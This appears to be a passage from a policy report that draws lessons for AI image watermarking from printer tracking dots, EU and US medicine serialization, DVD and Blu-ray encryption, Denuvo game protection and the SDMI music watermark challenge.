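Researchers at the Technical University of Dresden extended this work to 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, analysing 1,286 pages (Richter, Escher and colleagues, *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, 2018). Some of the pages came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005 (TU Dresden, *Yellow dots identify printers*, 2018).

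The researchers found four encoding systems, one of them previously unknown. Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* reports that the grids had 48, 64, 69 or 98 points and that each printer repeated its grid many times across the page. Because of this repetition, a torn or partly covered page can still be traced to its printer. The researchers could read the manufacturer and serial number from the patterns, and for some printers the date and time.

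The sample shows how the codes work across a wide range of machines. It was not a random sample of printers in use, and part of it was already 13 years old, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of printers on sale in 2018 added dots.

The researchers also released a free tool, DEDA, that decodes the dots and helps people hide them. A user cannot easily stop the printer from adding its pattern, but can add more dots so that the pattern no longer identifies anything. The user needs to know where to add them, according to The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018). Printers had been adding the dots for about 25 years by then. The dots were never hard to obscure, so the scheme probably lasted that long because hardly anyone knew they were there.

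### Police, leakers and privacy

The dots help police investigate counterfeiting. If one machine supplies fakes to several cities, the shared code links them even before police have a suspect. The manufacturer may also be able to match the serial number to a delivery address. By 2009 Europol, the EU's police agency, was offering to decode the dots for countries that asked. The Secret Service has said that it uses the information only to investigate counterfeiting, and if police do limit their use of the dots in this way, honest owners lose little.

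However, the dots were poorly suited to catching the home counterfeiters of the early 2000s, because they appear on pages from colour laser printers and copiers, while nearly all of Canada's forgers used inkjets. Murdoch and Laurie noted that tracing was harder with a cheap inkjet, which a forger could buy with cash and destroy after use. The agencies do not seem to have published how many cases the dots solved, so we cannot weigh a measured benefit against the loss of privacy.

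Use of the dots also spread beyond money. By 2007 Europol was handling more tracing requests about other documents than about forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. Some of those documents may have been forged passports or something equally serious, but the manufacturers had agreed to help protect banknotes, and no legislature seems to have debated whether police should be able to trace everything else people print in colour.

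In the best-known case, Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, sent a classified report to a news site in 2017, and the site published a scan. Errata Security, a security firm, showed that yellow dots on the scan recorded when the document had been printed and on which device. The Register wrote that the technique "helped to sink" Winner, while Sophos News (2018) called the dots possibly one of many clues. Sophos News is probably right, because the agency's own logs showed that only six people had printed the report, and Winner had been in email contact with the news site from a work computer. Still, anyone could read the dots, and they alone might have been enough to catch a source who had left fewer traces.

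EFF objected that printing a page feels private, and that the dots made printing a possible tool of surveillance without the owner's knowledge or consent. Governments did little about the secrecy. EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints* reported that a Dutch minister agreed manufacturers should inform their customers but did not require them to. EFF asked ten US agencies for records on the scheme, and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US banknotes, released some in December 2008.

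In a Digimarc patent, Rhoads described a less intrusive design, a copier that would address privacy concerns by adding its serial number only when it detected a banknote. This would have helped police trace counterfeiters without marking everyone else's pages, but forgers who got past the detector would also have escaped tracing. Police would have lost the ability to trace other documents, which privacy advocates would have counted as an advantage.

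### Identifying a machine or identifying a model

A printer's serial number can link a page to one office or household, but an AI watermark that identifies only the model links a picture to a company that may have hundreds of millions of users. Viewers can still use the watermark to check whether the picture is synthetic, and it reveals nothing about the person who made it.

A watermark without a user number is much less useful to the police. They can ask the provider to search its records for the picture, much as they asked printer manufacturers to look up a serial number, but this works only if the provider keeps such records. Privacy then depends on those records, over which courts and data protection laws have at least some control. A watermark with a user number would let anyone who can decode it link a person's pictures to one another, and whoever holds the list of users could name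 the person.

I would expect pressure to add user numbers anyway, because a mark that names only the model does nothing to deter an individual fraudster.

 The history of the dots is a reason to resist that pressure, since investigators found new uses for the code once it existed.

Secrecy also helped the printer scheme, but AI providers cannot rely on it. Buyers did not know about the dots, so they did not look for printers without them. A few manufacturers supplied nearly the whole market, and nobody could build a colour laser printer at home. AI users can read that the law requires marking, and those who dislike it can download a model that does not mark its output.

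Based on copiers, printers and image editors, we expect large AI providers to adopt watermarks when marking is cheap and a law is in force or expected, but anyone determined to avoid watermarks will still be able to use open-source tools. We also expect that if a watermark identifies individual users, authorities will eventually use it for more than its original purpose.

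## Serial numbers on medicine packs

Serialization gives each pack of medicine its own number, whereas a colour printer that adds tracking dots puts the same serial number on every page. Since February 2019, drug makers in the European Union have had to serialize prescription medicines and record each number in a shared database. Anyone can copy a number from one box to another, so the protection comes from the database, which shows whether somebody has already used that number.

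### One pack from the factory to the patient

The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011 required safety features on prescription medicines, and a later regulation set out the details. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), a review of the system's first five years, describes two features: a unique code and a tamper-evident seal.

The manufacturer prints the code on the pack as a two-dimensional barcode and uploads it to a European hub, which exchanges data with national databases. The pack then passes through one or more wholesalers, who must check packs at significant risk of being fake but can skip those that come straight from the manufacturer. A pharmacist scans the code when dispensing the medicine. If the code is valid and unused, the database marks it as used, which the rules call decommissioning. The scan raises an alert if the code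 has already been used or if no manufacturer uploaded it.

The code identifies only the box, so someone could open a genuine pack, replace the medicine and sell it with a valid code. For this reason, the law also requires a seal that shows if anyone has opened the pack. The EU rules don't specify how to make the seal or how a pharmacist should check it. An international standard offers guidance, but it is voluntary. The European Commission concluded that the lack of precise requirements can make the seal less effective.

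The code is a certifying mark, like a banknote's security features. But unlike a shopkeeper checking a banknote, a pharmacist scans a pack mainly because the law requires it. Pharmacists care about their patients, but almost every pack is genuine, so an individual scan rarely seems worth the trouble.

Manufacturers pay for the databases, and pharmacy staff spend time scanning the packs. Fimvo (2026), which runs Finland's system, counts about 450,000 verifications on a typical weekday. Assuming each takes five seconds, that is 625 hours of work a day, though staff would have scanned many of the packs at the till anyway. Scanning packs one by one is a particular burden for hospital pharmacies, because they handle so many. In March 2024 about 10% of the EU's healthcare institutions had still not connected to the system, compared with six of its more than 116,000 pharmacies.

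### False alerts

When the system started, it lacked the codes on many genuine packs. ECA Academy's *Track & Trace* reports that after seven months an estimated 40% of manufacturers and 25% of other users had not connected, although some of those manufacturers may not have made a batch since the launch.

The false-alert rate in this period was about 3%. The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), which runs the central hub, warned that false alerts might leave up to 2,000 products in short supply. It wanted pharmacists to keep dispensing packs that raised false alerts until the rate had fallen at least a hundredfold, according to RAPS, a professional society for medical regulation.

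National authorities therefore allowed "stabilisation periods", during which a pharmacist could inspect a pack that had raised an alert and dispense it anyway. Ireland ended its period in May 2022, according to the software company TraceLink. Six countries still had such a policy in March 2024.

| Date | Place | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EU system | about 3% |
| January 2023 | EU system | about 0.18% |
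| March 2024 | seven countries with high rates | 0.16% to 1.17% |
| 2025 | Finland | about 0.01% |
| December 2025 | EU system | 0.08% |

The January 2023 figure is calculated from the 56% fall over the next three years that Queirós reports in *EMVO and EMVS Update*. By the end of 2025 the alert rate had fallen almost fortyfold since the launch, but was still above EMVO's target of 0.05%. If that rate applies to all 14 billion transactions the system handles in a year, the system still produces about 11 million alerts annually.

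Most of these alerts come from ordinary errors, such as manufacturers uploading wrong data, scanners misreading codes, or staff scanning the same pack twice. Double scans are a problem because they leave the same trace in the database as a fake pack with a copied number.

Nobody knows what proportion of packs are fake, but suppose it is one in a million and every fake raises an alert. A pharmacist who scans 300 packs a day, 250 days a year, would come across a fake about once in 13 years. At the 2019 rate, the same pharmacist would get nine false alerts a day. Even at Finland's rate, there would be 100 false alerts for each real one.

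Staff in that position learn to treat an alert as a database error, and the stabilisation periods came close to making this official advice. Some pharmacists stopped decommissioning packs, blaming the alerts for delays and annoyed patients. In September 2023, 26% of medicines with safety features left the pharmacy with their codes still active, and by December 2025 this had fallen to about 10%. Each skipped scan helps forgers, because a copy of a still-active code will pass the check.

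Tolerating the alerts at first was probably right, because withholding 3% of genuine medicines would almost certainly have harmed more patients than the fakes did. But it's much harder to get people to take alerts seriously after they have spent three years dismissing them.

A similar calculation would apply to a platform that scans billions of pictures for AI watermarks, but a larger share of its alerts would be correct because AI pictures are far more common than fake medicines.

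### Greece and Italy

Fimvo's *Greece is fully connected to the EMVS* explains that Greece and Italy got six extra years to join the EMVS because they already had national systems for tracking packs. Belgium had the same option but joined at the start. Greece connected in 2025.

Italy is still in transition. Its new rules took effect in February 2025, but manufacturers can use the old national sticker instead of the new code and seal until February 8, 2027, according to guidance from AIFA, the Italian medicines regulator (*Chiarimenti sull'ambito di applicazione del D.Lgs. 6 febbraio 2025, n. 10*, 2025). Packs released by then can stay on sale until they expire, so a pack with a three-year shelf life could still be in a pharmacy in early 2030. Italy's database officially connected to the European system in May 2026, according to Medis' *Italy's transition to EU serialization*. Startmag's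 *Why digital healthcare is not taking off* reports that Italy had yet to adopt four of the nine measures needed to carry out the law.

The two countries that joined late already had a working mark. AI providers that have built their own watermarks may also be late to adopt a common standard, since switching would cost them money and bring them little benefit.

### Tracing packs in the United States

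The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies to document each change in a medicine's ownership, and to exchange and keep those records. If the records are complete, an investigator could work out which wholesaler introduced a suspect pack. The EU system doesn't record where a pack is, so a scan mainly shows whether its number is valid and unused.

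For the first ten years, companies could keep these documents on paper. Electronic tracing of individual packs was due to become compulsory on November 27, 2023. Three months before that date, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, said it would not enforce the requirement for another year. FDA's *DSCSA compliance policies establish 1-year stabilization period for implementing electronic systems* (2023) cites concerns about whether the supply chain was ready. More postponements followed:

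| Trading partner | Original date | Postponed to |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | November 27, 2023 | November 27, 2024, then May 27, 2025 |
| Wholesalers | November 27, 2023 | November 27, 2024, then August 27, 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies | November 27, 2023 | November 27, 2024, then November 27, 2025 |
| Small pharmacies | November 27, 2023 | November 27, 2024, then November 27, 2026, then November 27, 2027 |

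FDA's *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond the Stabilization Period* limited the extended 2025 deadlines to companies that had set up data connections with their trading partners or could document that they had tried. The larger companies seem to have used the extra time to prepare. Experts told RAPS that manufacturers were mostly ready by May 2025, and RAPS reported that most distributors met the August deadline.

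In August 2026, the FDA extended the exemption for small pharmacies by a year, so their November 27, 2026 deadline did not take effect. The exemption covers pharmacies whose owner employs no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. They don't need to apply for it, according to *A Refill on Relief* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

According to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, the agency wanted time to finish studying whether small pharmacies can trace individual packs, to publish the results for comment and to hold a public meeting. NCPA's *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) reports that more than 500 small pharmacies answered the FDA's survey. Small pharmacies must still deal only with authorized trading partners, investigate suspect products and keep access to transaction data.

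There was a reasonable case for each delay, since a pharmacy that can't match its records to its supplier's may have to turn away medicine that patients need. But repeated extensions reward waiting. A small pharmacy that bought tracing software in time for 2023 will have paid for it four years before its competitors had to. The FDA warned companies in 2023 not to treat the first delay as an excuse to wait, but the deadline for small pharmacies is now 14 years after Congress passed the law. The EU has also briefly delayed its AI marking duty, although a failed watermark wouldn't keep patients from getting medicine.

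### The Ozempic pens of 2023

In October 2023 EMA, the EU's medicines agency, warned that fake pens of the diabetes medicine Ozempic had turned up at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. Ozempic was a tempting target because it was in short supply, partly due to its use for weight loss. Laboratory tests showed that suspect pens contained insulin instead of semaglutide, the drug on the label, according to EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches*. Insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar in someone who doesn't need it.

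The fake Ozempic pens had batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers copied from genuine packs, so they would have passed a check that only confirmed the number existed. But when someone scanned the packs, the database showed the numbers as inactive, probably because pharmacies had already dispensed the genuine packs. In *European Medicines Agency warns about falsified Ozempic products*, the Finnish regulator Fimea also credits the safety features with the discovery.

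By then the fakes had got well into the legal trade. They came from wholesalers in Austria and Germany, and regulators there found that these firms had not followed required procedures, including security measures. *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023), by the British regulator MHRA, reports that both UK wholesalers had received the pens from legitimate suppliers. The MHRA said it had accounted for all the affected pens in the UK. EMA found no evidence that any legal pharmacy had dispensed one.

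The outcome could have been worse if the forgers had copied numbers from packs that were still on the shelf. If a pharmacist scans a fake before the genuine pack, the database accepts the fake and raises an alert only when someone scans the genuine one. Even then, a forger who prints one number on 1,000 boxes can get at most one of them past the check, if every pharmacist scans. Forgers therefore need roughly one active number for every fake, and they must use each number before a pharmacy dispenses the real pack.

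AI marks can't work this way, because people legitimately copy pictures any number of times. If an attacker copies a watermark from one picture to another, the repeated mark won't look suspicious. Signed metadata avoids this problem by tying the signature to the content.

### HIV medicines with false papers

Two brothers in Maryland owned Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler that bought HIV medicines on the black market and sold more than $92 million worth to American pharmacies. The Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted* describes a supplier who bought bottles from patients on the street, removed the prescription labels and shipped the bottles in boxes scavenged from the trash, including a diaper box.

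The brothers used falsified papers to make the bottles appear to come from legitimate distributors. These papers are supposed to trace a medicine back to its manufacturer. The indictment also accused the men of buying medicines that had no such papers, according to ArcaMax.

Pharmacies repeatedly complained that bottles were dirty or had been tampered with. At least a dozen bottles contained the wrong medicine. One patient took an antipsychotic, thinking it was HIV medication, and lost consciousness for 24 hours. The company's compliance director repeatedly warned the owners.

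A jury convicted the brothers in October 2025, and they received a total of 38 years in prison in March 2026, according to HHS-OIG's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced* (2026). The case is under appeal. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, a campaign group, says the case is one of several prosecutions that followed a lawsuit by the drug maker Gilead, which accused 140 companies and individuals of selling fake and diverted medicines with forged tracing documents.

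Many of the bottles were genuine, so their serial numbers would have been too. In the EU, the pharmacy that first dispensed a bottle should have decommissioned its number, and a second pharmacy would then have got an alert. American electronic records could expose the same fraud if someone compared them with the records of each previous owner. In paper records, a dishonest wholesaler could invent those owners. Prosecutors brought the case in 2024, before the larger companies had to trace packs electronically, so it isn't evidence against the new system. But it suggests that pharmacies still using the old methods are an obvious place to sell such bottles.

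The European system has its own gap, because a pack stolen before it is dispensed keeps an active number until someone notices the theft and has the number blocked. The Commission's review mentions a colon-cancer medicine that criminals stole from hospitals, altered and sold back into the legal supply chain through wholesalers.

### Sellers who never scan

Most of the falsified medicines that European authorities detect are outside the legal supply chain, often on unauthorised websites. The usual targets are expensive medicines, such as cancer injections, and "lifestyle drugs", such as steroids and sexual enhancers. An illegal online pharmacy doesn't scan its packs, and its customers can't check the database, so it can sell boxes with copied codes, invented codes or no codes. It also sends small parcels, which the authorities struggle to intercept.

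The EU has a common logo that certifies legal online pharmacies rather than individual packs. A fraudulent website can copy the logo. Buyers can detect a copy by clicking on it to check that it leads to the official register, but someone who wants steroids without a prescription has little reason to do so.

Illegal pharmacies operate outside the serialization system, just as some AI providers don't mark their output. Patients can avoid these pharmacies by going to an ordinary one, where staff check the packs for them. People who look at pictures online can't avoid unmarked ones this way, because marked and unmarked pictures appear in the same feed.

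### Checking by text message

Falsified medicines are a bigger problem in poorer countries. The World Health Organization estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries was substandard or falsified. Serialization could address only part of this problem, because the estimate includes medicines that a legitimate factory made badly or that spoiled in storage, and these can have valid serial numbers.

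Nigeria's medicines regulator has backed a scheme that lets patients check medicines themselves, using labels from companies such as Sproxil. The buyer scratches a panel on the pack, texts the hidden code and gets a reply that shows whether the code is valid. Patients have a stronger reason to check than a pharmacist who scans hundreds of boxes a day. The panel also makes it harder to copy codes from packs on a shelf.

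The scheme still depends on patients knowing that a pack should have a panel. A forger could also print a different phone number on the box and send a reassuring reply to everyone who contacts it. I think this second weakness matters for AI too, because people who get used to checking pictures online will also find fake checking services.

### Fewer fakes or better detection?

There is no good evidence that the EU system has reduced the total amount of falsified medicine. EMA recorded 30 potential cases between 2011 and 2016, and 11 confirmed cases between 2019 and the Commission's review. These figures are not directly comparable because only the second is limited to confirmed cases. They also leave out medicines that only national regulators had approved. Authorities did not monitor falsification consistently before the new rules, so there is no reliable baseline.

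There may also have been few falsified medicines in the legal supply chain to begin with. All the national authorities that answered a survey for the Commission thought their supply chains had been safe before the rules, and wholesalers and pharmacists said the same. They may have been too confident, since nobody was scanning packs at the time, but their answers make a large hidden problem less likely.

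The evidence that the system improves detection is stronger. The Ozempic pens had genuine numbers and had passed through several companies, but the database still exposed them. The Commission also argues that the system makes it harder to bring fakes into the legal supply chain. That is plausible, but some forgers have probably switched to selling through websites, and nobody has measured how many.

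Based on the experience with medicine packs, we expect AI marking rules to take effect late and to work mainly among companies that already obey the law. We also expect people to start ignoring detectors that often raise false alarms.

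## Encryption on DVDs, Blu-ray discs and games

A fake medicine can get through when a pharmacist doesn't scan the pack. Film studios wanted DVD protection that didn't depend on anyone checking the discs, so they encrypted the films and let only approved players decrypt them. Although encryption, unlike a mark, doesn't show where a film came from, the studios had much the same problem as a government that wants AI providers to add watermarks, because they needed hundreds of companies to follow rules that customers disliked.

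### Keys in exchange for rules

People can copy a digital film any number of times without losing quality, which was never true of video cassettes. The studios therefore adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996, and the first DVDs went on sale early the next year.

An encrypted DVD holds both the film and the key that decrypts it, but that key is also encrypted. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained the arrangement to a California court in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement* (2001). A title key decrypts each film file, and a disk key decrypts the title keys. The disc carries 409 encrypted copies of the disk key, each for a different player key. A player uses its own key to decrypt the matching copy, then decrypts the title key and finally the film.

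To get a player key, a manufacturer had to sign a licence that required it to keep the keys secret and leave out any digital output that people could use to copy protected films. The licence cost only an administrative fee, about $9,200 for each category of product, according to the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). Hundreds of companies accepted these terms.

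Manufacturers accepted the DVD licence because a player without a key couldn't play Hollywood films, and hardly anyone would have bought one. An AI image generator works well without a watermark, and some customers prefer it that way. A government can take the same approach as the DVD licence only if it controls something that AI providers need, most obviously access to its market.

### DeCSS

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms worked out the CSS algorithm and keys from a licensed player. They used this information to write DeCSS, a free Windows program that saved an unprotected copy of a film to a hard drive. The studios' expert later used it to decrypt *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes.

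The Register (1999) traced the leak to XingDVD, a software player made by a subsidiary of RealNetworks. Its developers had not protected the key as the licence required. When a system relies on hundreds of companies to keep a secret, carelessness at any one of them can compromise it.

The studios responded by leaving the Xing key off new discs, so XingDVD could not play them. This did little to stop copying, because CSS itself was weak. Its algorithm was poor, and its keys were only 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possibilities, few by the standards of encryption. Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, saw no reason for such a short key and thought nobody should be surprised that CSS failed. Before the end of 1999, other programmers had recovered all the player keys, and later programs didn't need one.

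### The ban on circumvention

The studios could also use a new law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). It prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately prohibits offering the public a tool designed mainly for that purpose. In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, whose website offered DeCSS and linked to other sites that did.

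Corley's lawyers argued that a cipher as weak as CSS did not "effectively" control access, so the law did not protect it. Judge Lewis Kaplan replied that the cipher's strength was irrelevant, since the law would otherwise protect only measures that nobody could break. The law covers any measure that normally requires authorised information, such as a key, to get at the work.

The defence also said Johansen had written DeCSS so that people could watch DVDs on Linux computers, which had no licensed player at the time. Kaplan doubted this, since DeCSS ran on Windows, but held that the motive didn't matter because the law banned offering the tool. On free speech, he accepted that computer code expresses ideas but ruled that the government may regulate what the code does.

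Kaplan acknowledged that the ban also hindered lawful uses of films. Encryption blocks these uses as well as piracy, and someone with a legitimate reason to copy a scene may need the same tool as a pirate. He thought Congress had already weighed this problem when it passed the law.

The most practical objection to an order was that it would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he reasoned that accepting it as a defence would let anyone who expected a court order escape it by getting enough other people to break the law first. In August 2000 the court barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it in order to spread it. An appeals court upheld the decision in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001).

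### What happened to the code

The lawsuit seems to have made DeCSS easier to find, at least at first. After a preliminary order in January 2000, Corley removed the program but asked readers to post their own copies. By July the magazine's list of sites offering it had grown to nearly 500.

In September 2001, a year after the ruling, Touretzky searched for the source code of a similar program, css-auth. Fifteen of the 28 websites he examined had a copy, and most of the others linked to one. The copies were on servers in several countries, including the United States. Other people had turned the algorithm into a song and a 456-stanza haiku.

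Touretzky had testified for Corley and hosted a large collection of these programs, so he was hardly neutral, but anyone could have repeated the search. The search doesn't show how many copies there would have been without the ruling, but a person needs only one copy, so the number hardly matters.

The ban probably had more effect on companies. An American electronics maker that openly sold a DVD copier would have risked a lawsuit from every major studio, so people who wanted to copy DVDs had to look for the software. That may have put off many casual users, and DVDs kept selling well.

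### Revoking players

HD DVD and Blu-ray, two rival high-definition formats, went on sale in 2006 with a new encryption system called AACS. Its designers assumed that someone would eventually extract the keys from a player, so they planned for revocation, which means making new discs that a compromised player can't decrypt.

According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, each player contains secret device keys, from which it can calculate many processing keys. A disc carries several encrypted copies of its title key, and each copy needs a different processing key to decrypt it. To play a disc, the player finds a copy that it can decrypt.

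Revocation then works as follows:

1. Somebody extracts the keys from a player and uses them to copy discs.
2. The AACS licensing authority works out which player the keys came from.
3. The authority gives the manufacturer 90 days' notice, so that it can send customers an update with new keys.
4. Disc makers change the locked title keys on new discs so that the old keys no longer open any of them.
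5. Players with the update can play the new discs, while players without it and copying programs that rely on the old keys cannot.

The factory presses the encrypted title keys into each disc, where they can't be changed, so a leaked key that opens a disc today will still open it in twenty years.

### The processing key of 2007

In February 2007 an online forum member using the name Arnezami published a processing key that apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. Earlier leaks had mostly involved title keys, each of which opened a single film. This key worked so widely because of a quirk in how the designers had chosen the first processing keys.

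The licensing authority sent legal letters to websites that published the key, which was a long number. People responded by posting it widely, and by May 2 a Google search found 320,000 pages containing it (Zuckerman, 2007). Users of Digg, a site where readers chose the news, posted it so persistently that the company took their side and published the number itself. The Tech's *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007) pointed out that the number was of little use without technical skill and special software, so the direct threat to the studios may have been small.

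The first discs that blocked the leaked keys were due in shops on May 22, about three months after the leak, but their copy protection was broken before they went on sale. SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, had secretly extracted keys from another player and waited to use them until the authority had revoked the old ones. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) noted that the authority could revoke the new key too, but only after another 90 days' notice, and that attackers could keep several keys in reserve.

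### How much a delay is worth

Revocation can still pay if it keeps new discs safe while they are selling best. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) put this into a simple model. Suppose an attacker needs C days on average to compromise a new player, and the extra revenue that protection brings to a disc fades with a time constant of L days, so that most of it arrives in the first L days. If both sides play well, the studios keep roughly this share of what perfect protection would earn them:

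C / (C + L)

The studios keep a fifth if C is three weeks and L is twelve, and four-fifths if those values are reversed. Princeton CITP guessed that C would be weeks and L months, which would leave the studios with the smaller share. But it had no good data, and one reader argued from the DVD sales charts that L was only two or three weeks.

### The darknet argument

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by four Microsoft engineers (Biddle, England and colleagues), was more pessimistic. It used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from swapping discs to file-sharing networks. It assumed that some buyers of any popular work will get it in a form they can copy, that people will copy things if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. If these assumptions hold, one unprotected copy can supply everyone.

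That first copy is so hard to prevent because a popular film has so many buyers. Suppose a film sells a million copies and only one buyer in 100,000 is able and willing to break the protection. On average, ten buyers will do it. If buyers act independently, the chance that nobody does is about one in 22,000.

Biddle and colleagues also warned that stronger protection could reduce sales, because a song that plays only on approved devices is worse than a free pirated copy. They advised sellers to compete on convenience and price instead. They expected mandatory watermark detectors to fail too, partly because customers would prefer devices without them.

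Biddle and colleagues conceded that even weak protection would be highly effective if people could share only within small, separate groups. The value of protection depends on how quickly the first copy appears and how quickly it spreads. Computer games provide some of the best evidence on how much a delay helps.

### Games protected by Denuvo

Denuvo is software that publishers build into PC games to stop people from running unauthorised copies. These games are a good test of DRM because many make most of their sales in their first weeks, and Denuvo has lasted that long in some games but not in others.

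William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released between 2014 and 2022 on Steam, the largest PC games store. He treated the timing of each crack (a version with the protection disabled) as close to random. That is plausible because, according to heise online's *Games*, neither expensive nor well-reviewed games were cracked sooner than others. He could then compare the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games still protected.

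A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, while a crack after six weeks cost about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. After twelve weeks, most games earned so little that a crack made practically no difference, and Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove Denuvo with almost no loss.

These numbers also give a rough value for L. If the loss fades at a steady rate from 20% to 5% over six weeks, L is a little over four weeks. Princeton CITP's formula works for games too if cracks arrive at random. Protection that lasts an average of four weeks would save about half as much as perfect protection, and protection that lasts an average of one week would save about a fifth as much.

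Volckmann had no sales figures, so the study estimates revenue from user reviews and player counts. Every game in the sample used Denuvo, so the 20% measures the loss from a crack, not the net benefit of buying the protection. Publishers also have to pay for Denuvo, and some customers dislike it enough not to buy the game. Still, the result contradicts the strong form of the darknet argument, because delaying free copies by a few weeks was worth a lot of money even though everyone could eventually get one.

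### Denuvo in 2026

Denuvo now has trouble providing that delay. For a long time it was the only reliable way to keep a big new game off piracy sites at launch, according to McNally's *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (2026). In September 2026 crackers broke its protection on six games in about 24 hours, according to CHIP Online's *Denuvo için 24 saatlik kabus* (2026). One of them was *Mortal Kombat 1*, released in 2023, so going by Volckmann's figures, that crack probably cost its publisher very little.

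The same month, Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 over cracks for 26 games. Another group, DenuvOwO, then announced that it was stopping (Sobiraj, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, 2026). By late November, however, Denuvo's requests for information had not revealed who voices38 was. The company planned to ask cryptocurrency services and internet providers next (Sobiraj, *Denuvo versus voices38*, 2026). A lawsuit can evidently deter some crackers even when the defendant remains unidentified.

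Some publishers already treat Denuvo as temporary. The maker of *007 First Light* added it days before release and removed it from the Steam version about two months later (TechSpot, *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version*, 2026). This was slightly earlier than Volckmann's twelve weeks, but most of the benefit would have come by then.

### Music without DRM

The four major record labels dropped DRM on downloads at different times from 2007 onwards, so the economist Laurina Zhang could compare albums whose label had dropped it with albums whose label had not yet. In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018), Zhang found that removing DRM raised digital sales by about 10%. Sales of less popular albums rose by about 30%, while sales of the best-selling albums did not rise.

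Zhang's explanation is that easier sharing helps people discover music they would not otherwise have heard, whereas people already know about famous albums. Some buyers may have switched from CDs to downloads once the downloads worked on any device, in which case the labels' total gain was smaller than 10%.

This fits Biddle and colleagues' prediction and doesn't conflict with Volckmann's result. The same songs were already on sale on unencrypted CDs, so DRM on the downloads inconvenienced customers without keeping the music off file-sharing networks. A new game protected by Denuvo had no unprotected edition on sale. DRM seems to be profitable only while the product is new and people can't get a free copy without breaking the DRM.

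### Convenient legal services

Piracy can also fall because people find a better alternative, whether or not DRM works. Subscribers to a music streaming service get immediate access to millions of songs for a monthly fee, so they have little reason to hunt for pirated files of doubtful quality. The big streaming services use DRM themselves, so their popularity can't be due to its removal.

The American network NBC provided a cleaner test when it withdrew its programmes from Apple's iTunes store in December 2007. Brett Danaher and colleagues, in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (2010), found that piracy of those programmes then rose by about 11%. The iTunes versions had DRM, so some viewers had been willing to pay for restricted copies as long as they were easy to get.

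Legal music services probably explain more of the long-term decline in music piracy than encryption or lawsuits do. Legal access can't easily explain Volckmann's result, though, because all 86 games were sold in the same convenient store and the cracked ones still lost revenue.

Delaying a crack is likely to help AI watermarks less than it helps games. Voices38 had to release a separate crack for each game, while a tool that removes one provider's watermark may work on every picture that carries it, as DeCSS worked on every DVD. A game publisher also needs only a few weeks of protection, but people may want to know where a picture came from years later. Convenience is more likely to help AI watermarks, because most users will not look for an unmarked model if the marked one is better and easier to use.

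Based on DVDs, Blu-ray discs and games, we expect that a single published tool will defeat a watermark on everything that already carries it. We also expect that banning such tools will deter companies and casual users but won't eliminate the tools.

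## Watermarks in music and film

Once somebody has decrypted a film, encryption no longer protects the copy. A watermark stays in the sound or picture, so record labels and film studios hoped that players could recognise a pirated copy and refuse to play it. The labels' project stalled in 2001. The studios got further, and since 2012 the Blu-ray licence has required players to check soundtracks for a watermark.

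### Telling new music from old

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium of about 180 music, electronics and software companies, formed in late 1998 in response to MP3 files. It wanted portable players to reject pirated music. Its executive director, Leonardo Chiariglione, explains in *Opening Content Protection* that the main difficulty was the billions of unprotected CDs people already owned and expected to keep playing. SDMI therefore decided to restrict only new releases, so players had to tell new music from old.

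Under the plan, a player would first look for a robust watermark, which survives compression and would identify a recording as new. If the player didn't find one, it would treat the music as old and play it without restriction. If it did, it would then check whether somebody had compressed the music without permission. One candidate for this second check was a fragile watermark, which MP3 compression destroys. A song with the robust mark but no fragile one had probably been an MP3 file at some point, so the player would refuse to play it.

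The robust watermark was therefore a flagging mark, and if a pirate removed it from a new song, players would treat the song as an old, unmarked one. SDMI couldn't fix this by having its players reject unmarked music, because they would then have rejected every CD people already owned.

In 1999 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) chose a robust watermark from Verance, but a year later it was still looking for a technology to perform the second check.

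### The challenge of autumn 2000

In September 2000 Chiariglione published an open letter inviting anyone to break the remaining candidates. BetaNews' *Help Wanted* (2000) reprinted the letter, which offered up to $10,000. Entrants had about three weeks to attack six technologies, four of which were watermarks.

For each watermark, entrants received three music files, each two minutes long:

1. a song without the watermark
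2. the same song with the watermark
3. a different song with the watermark.

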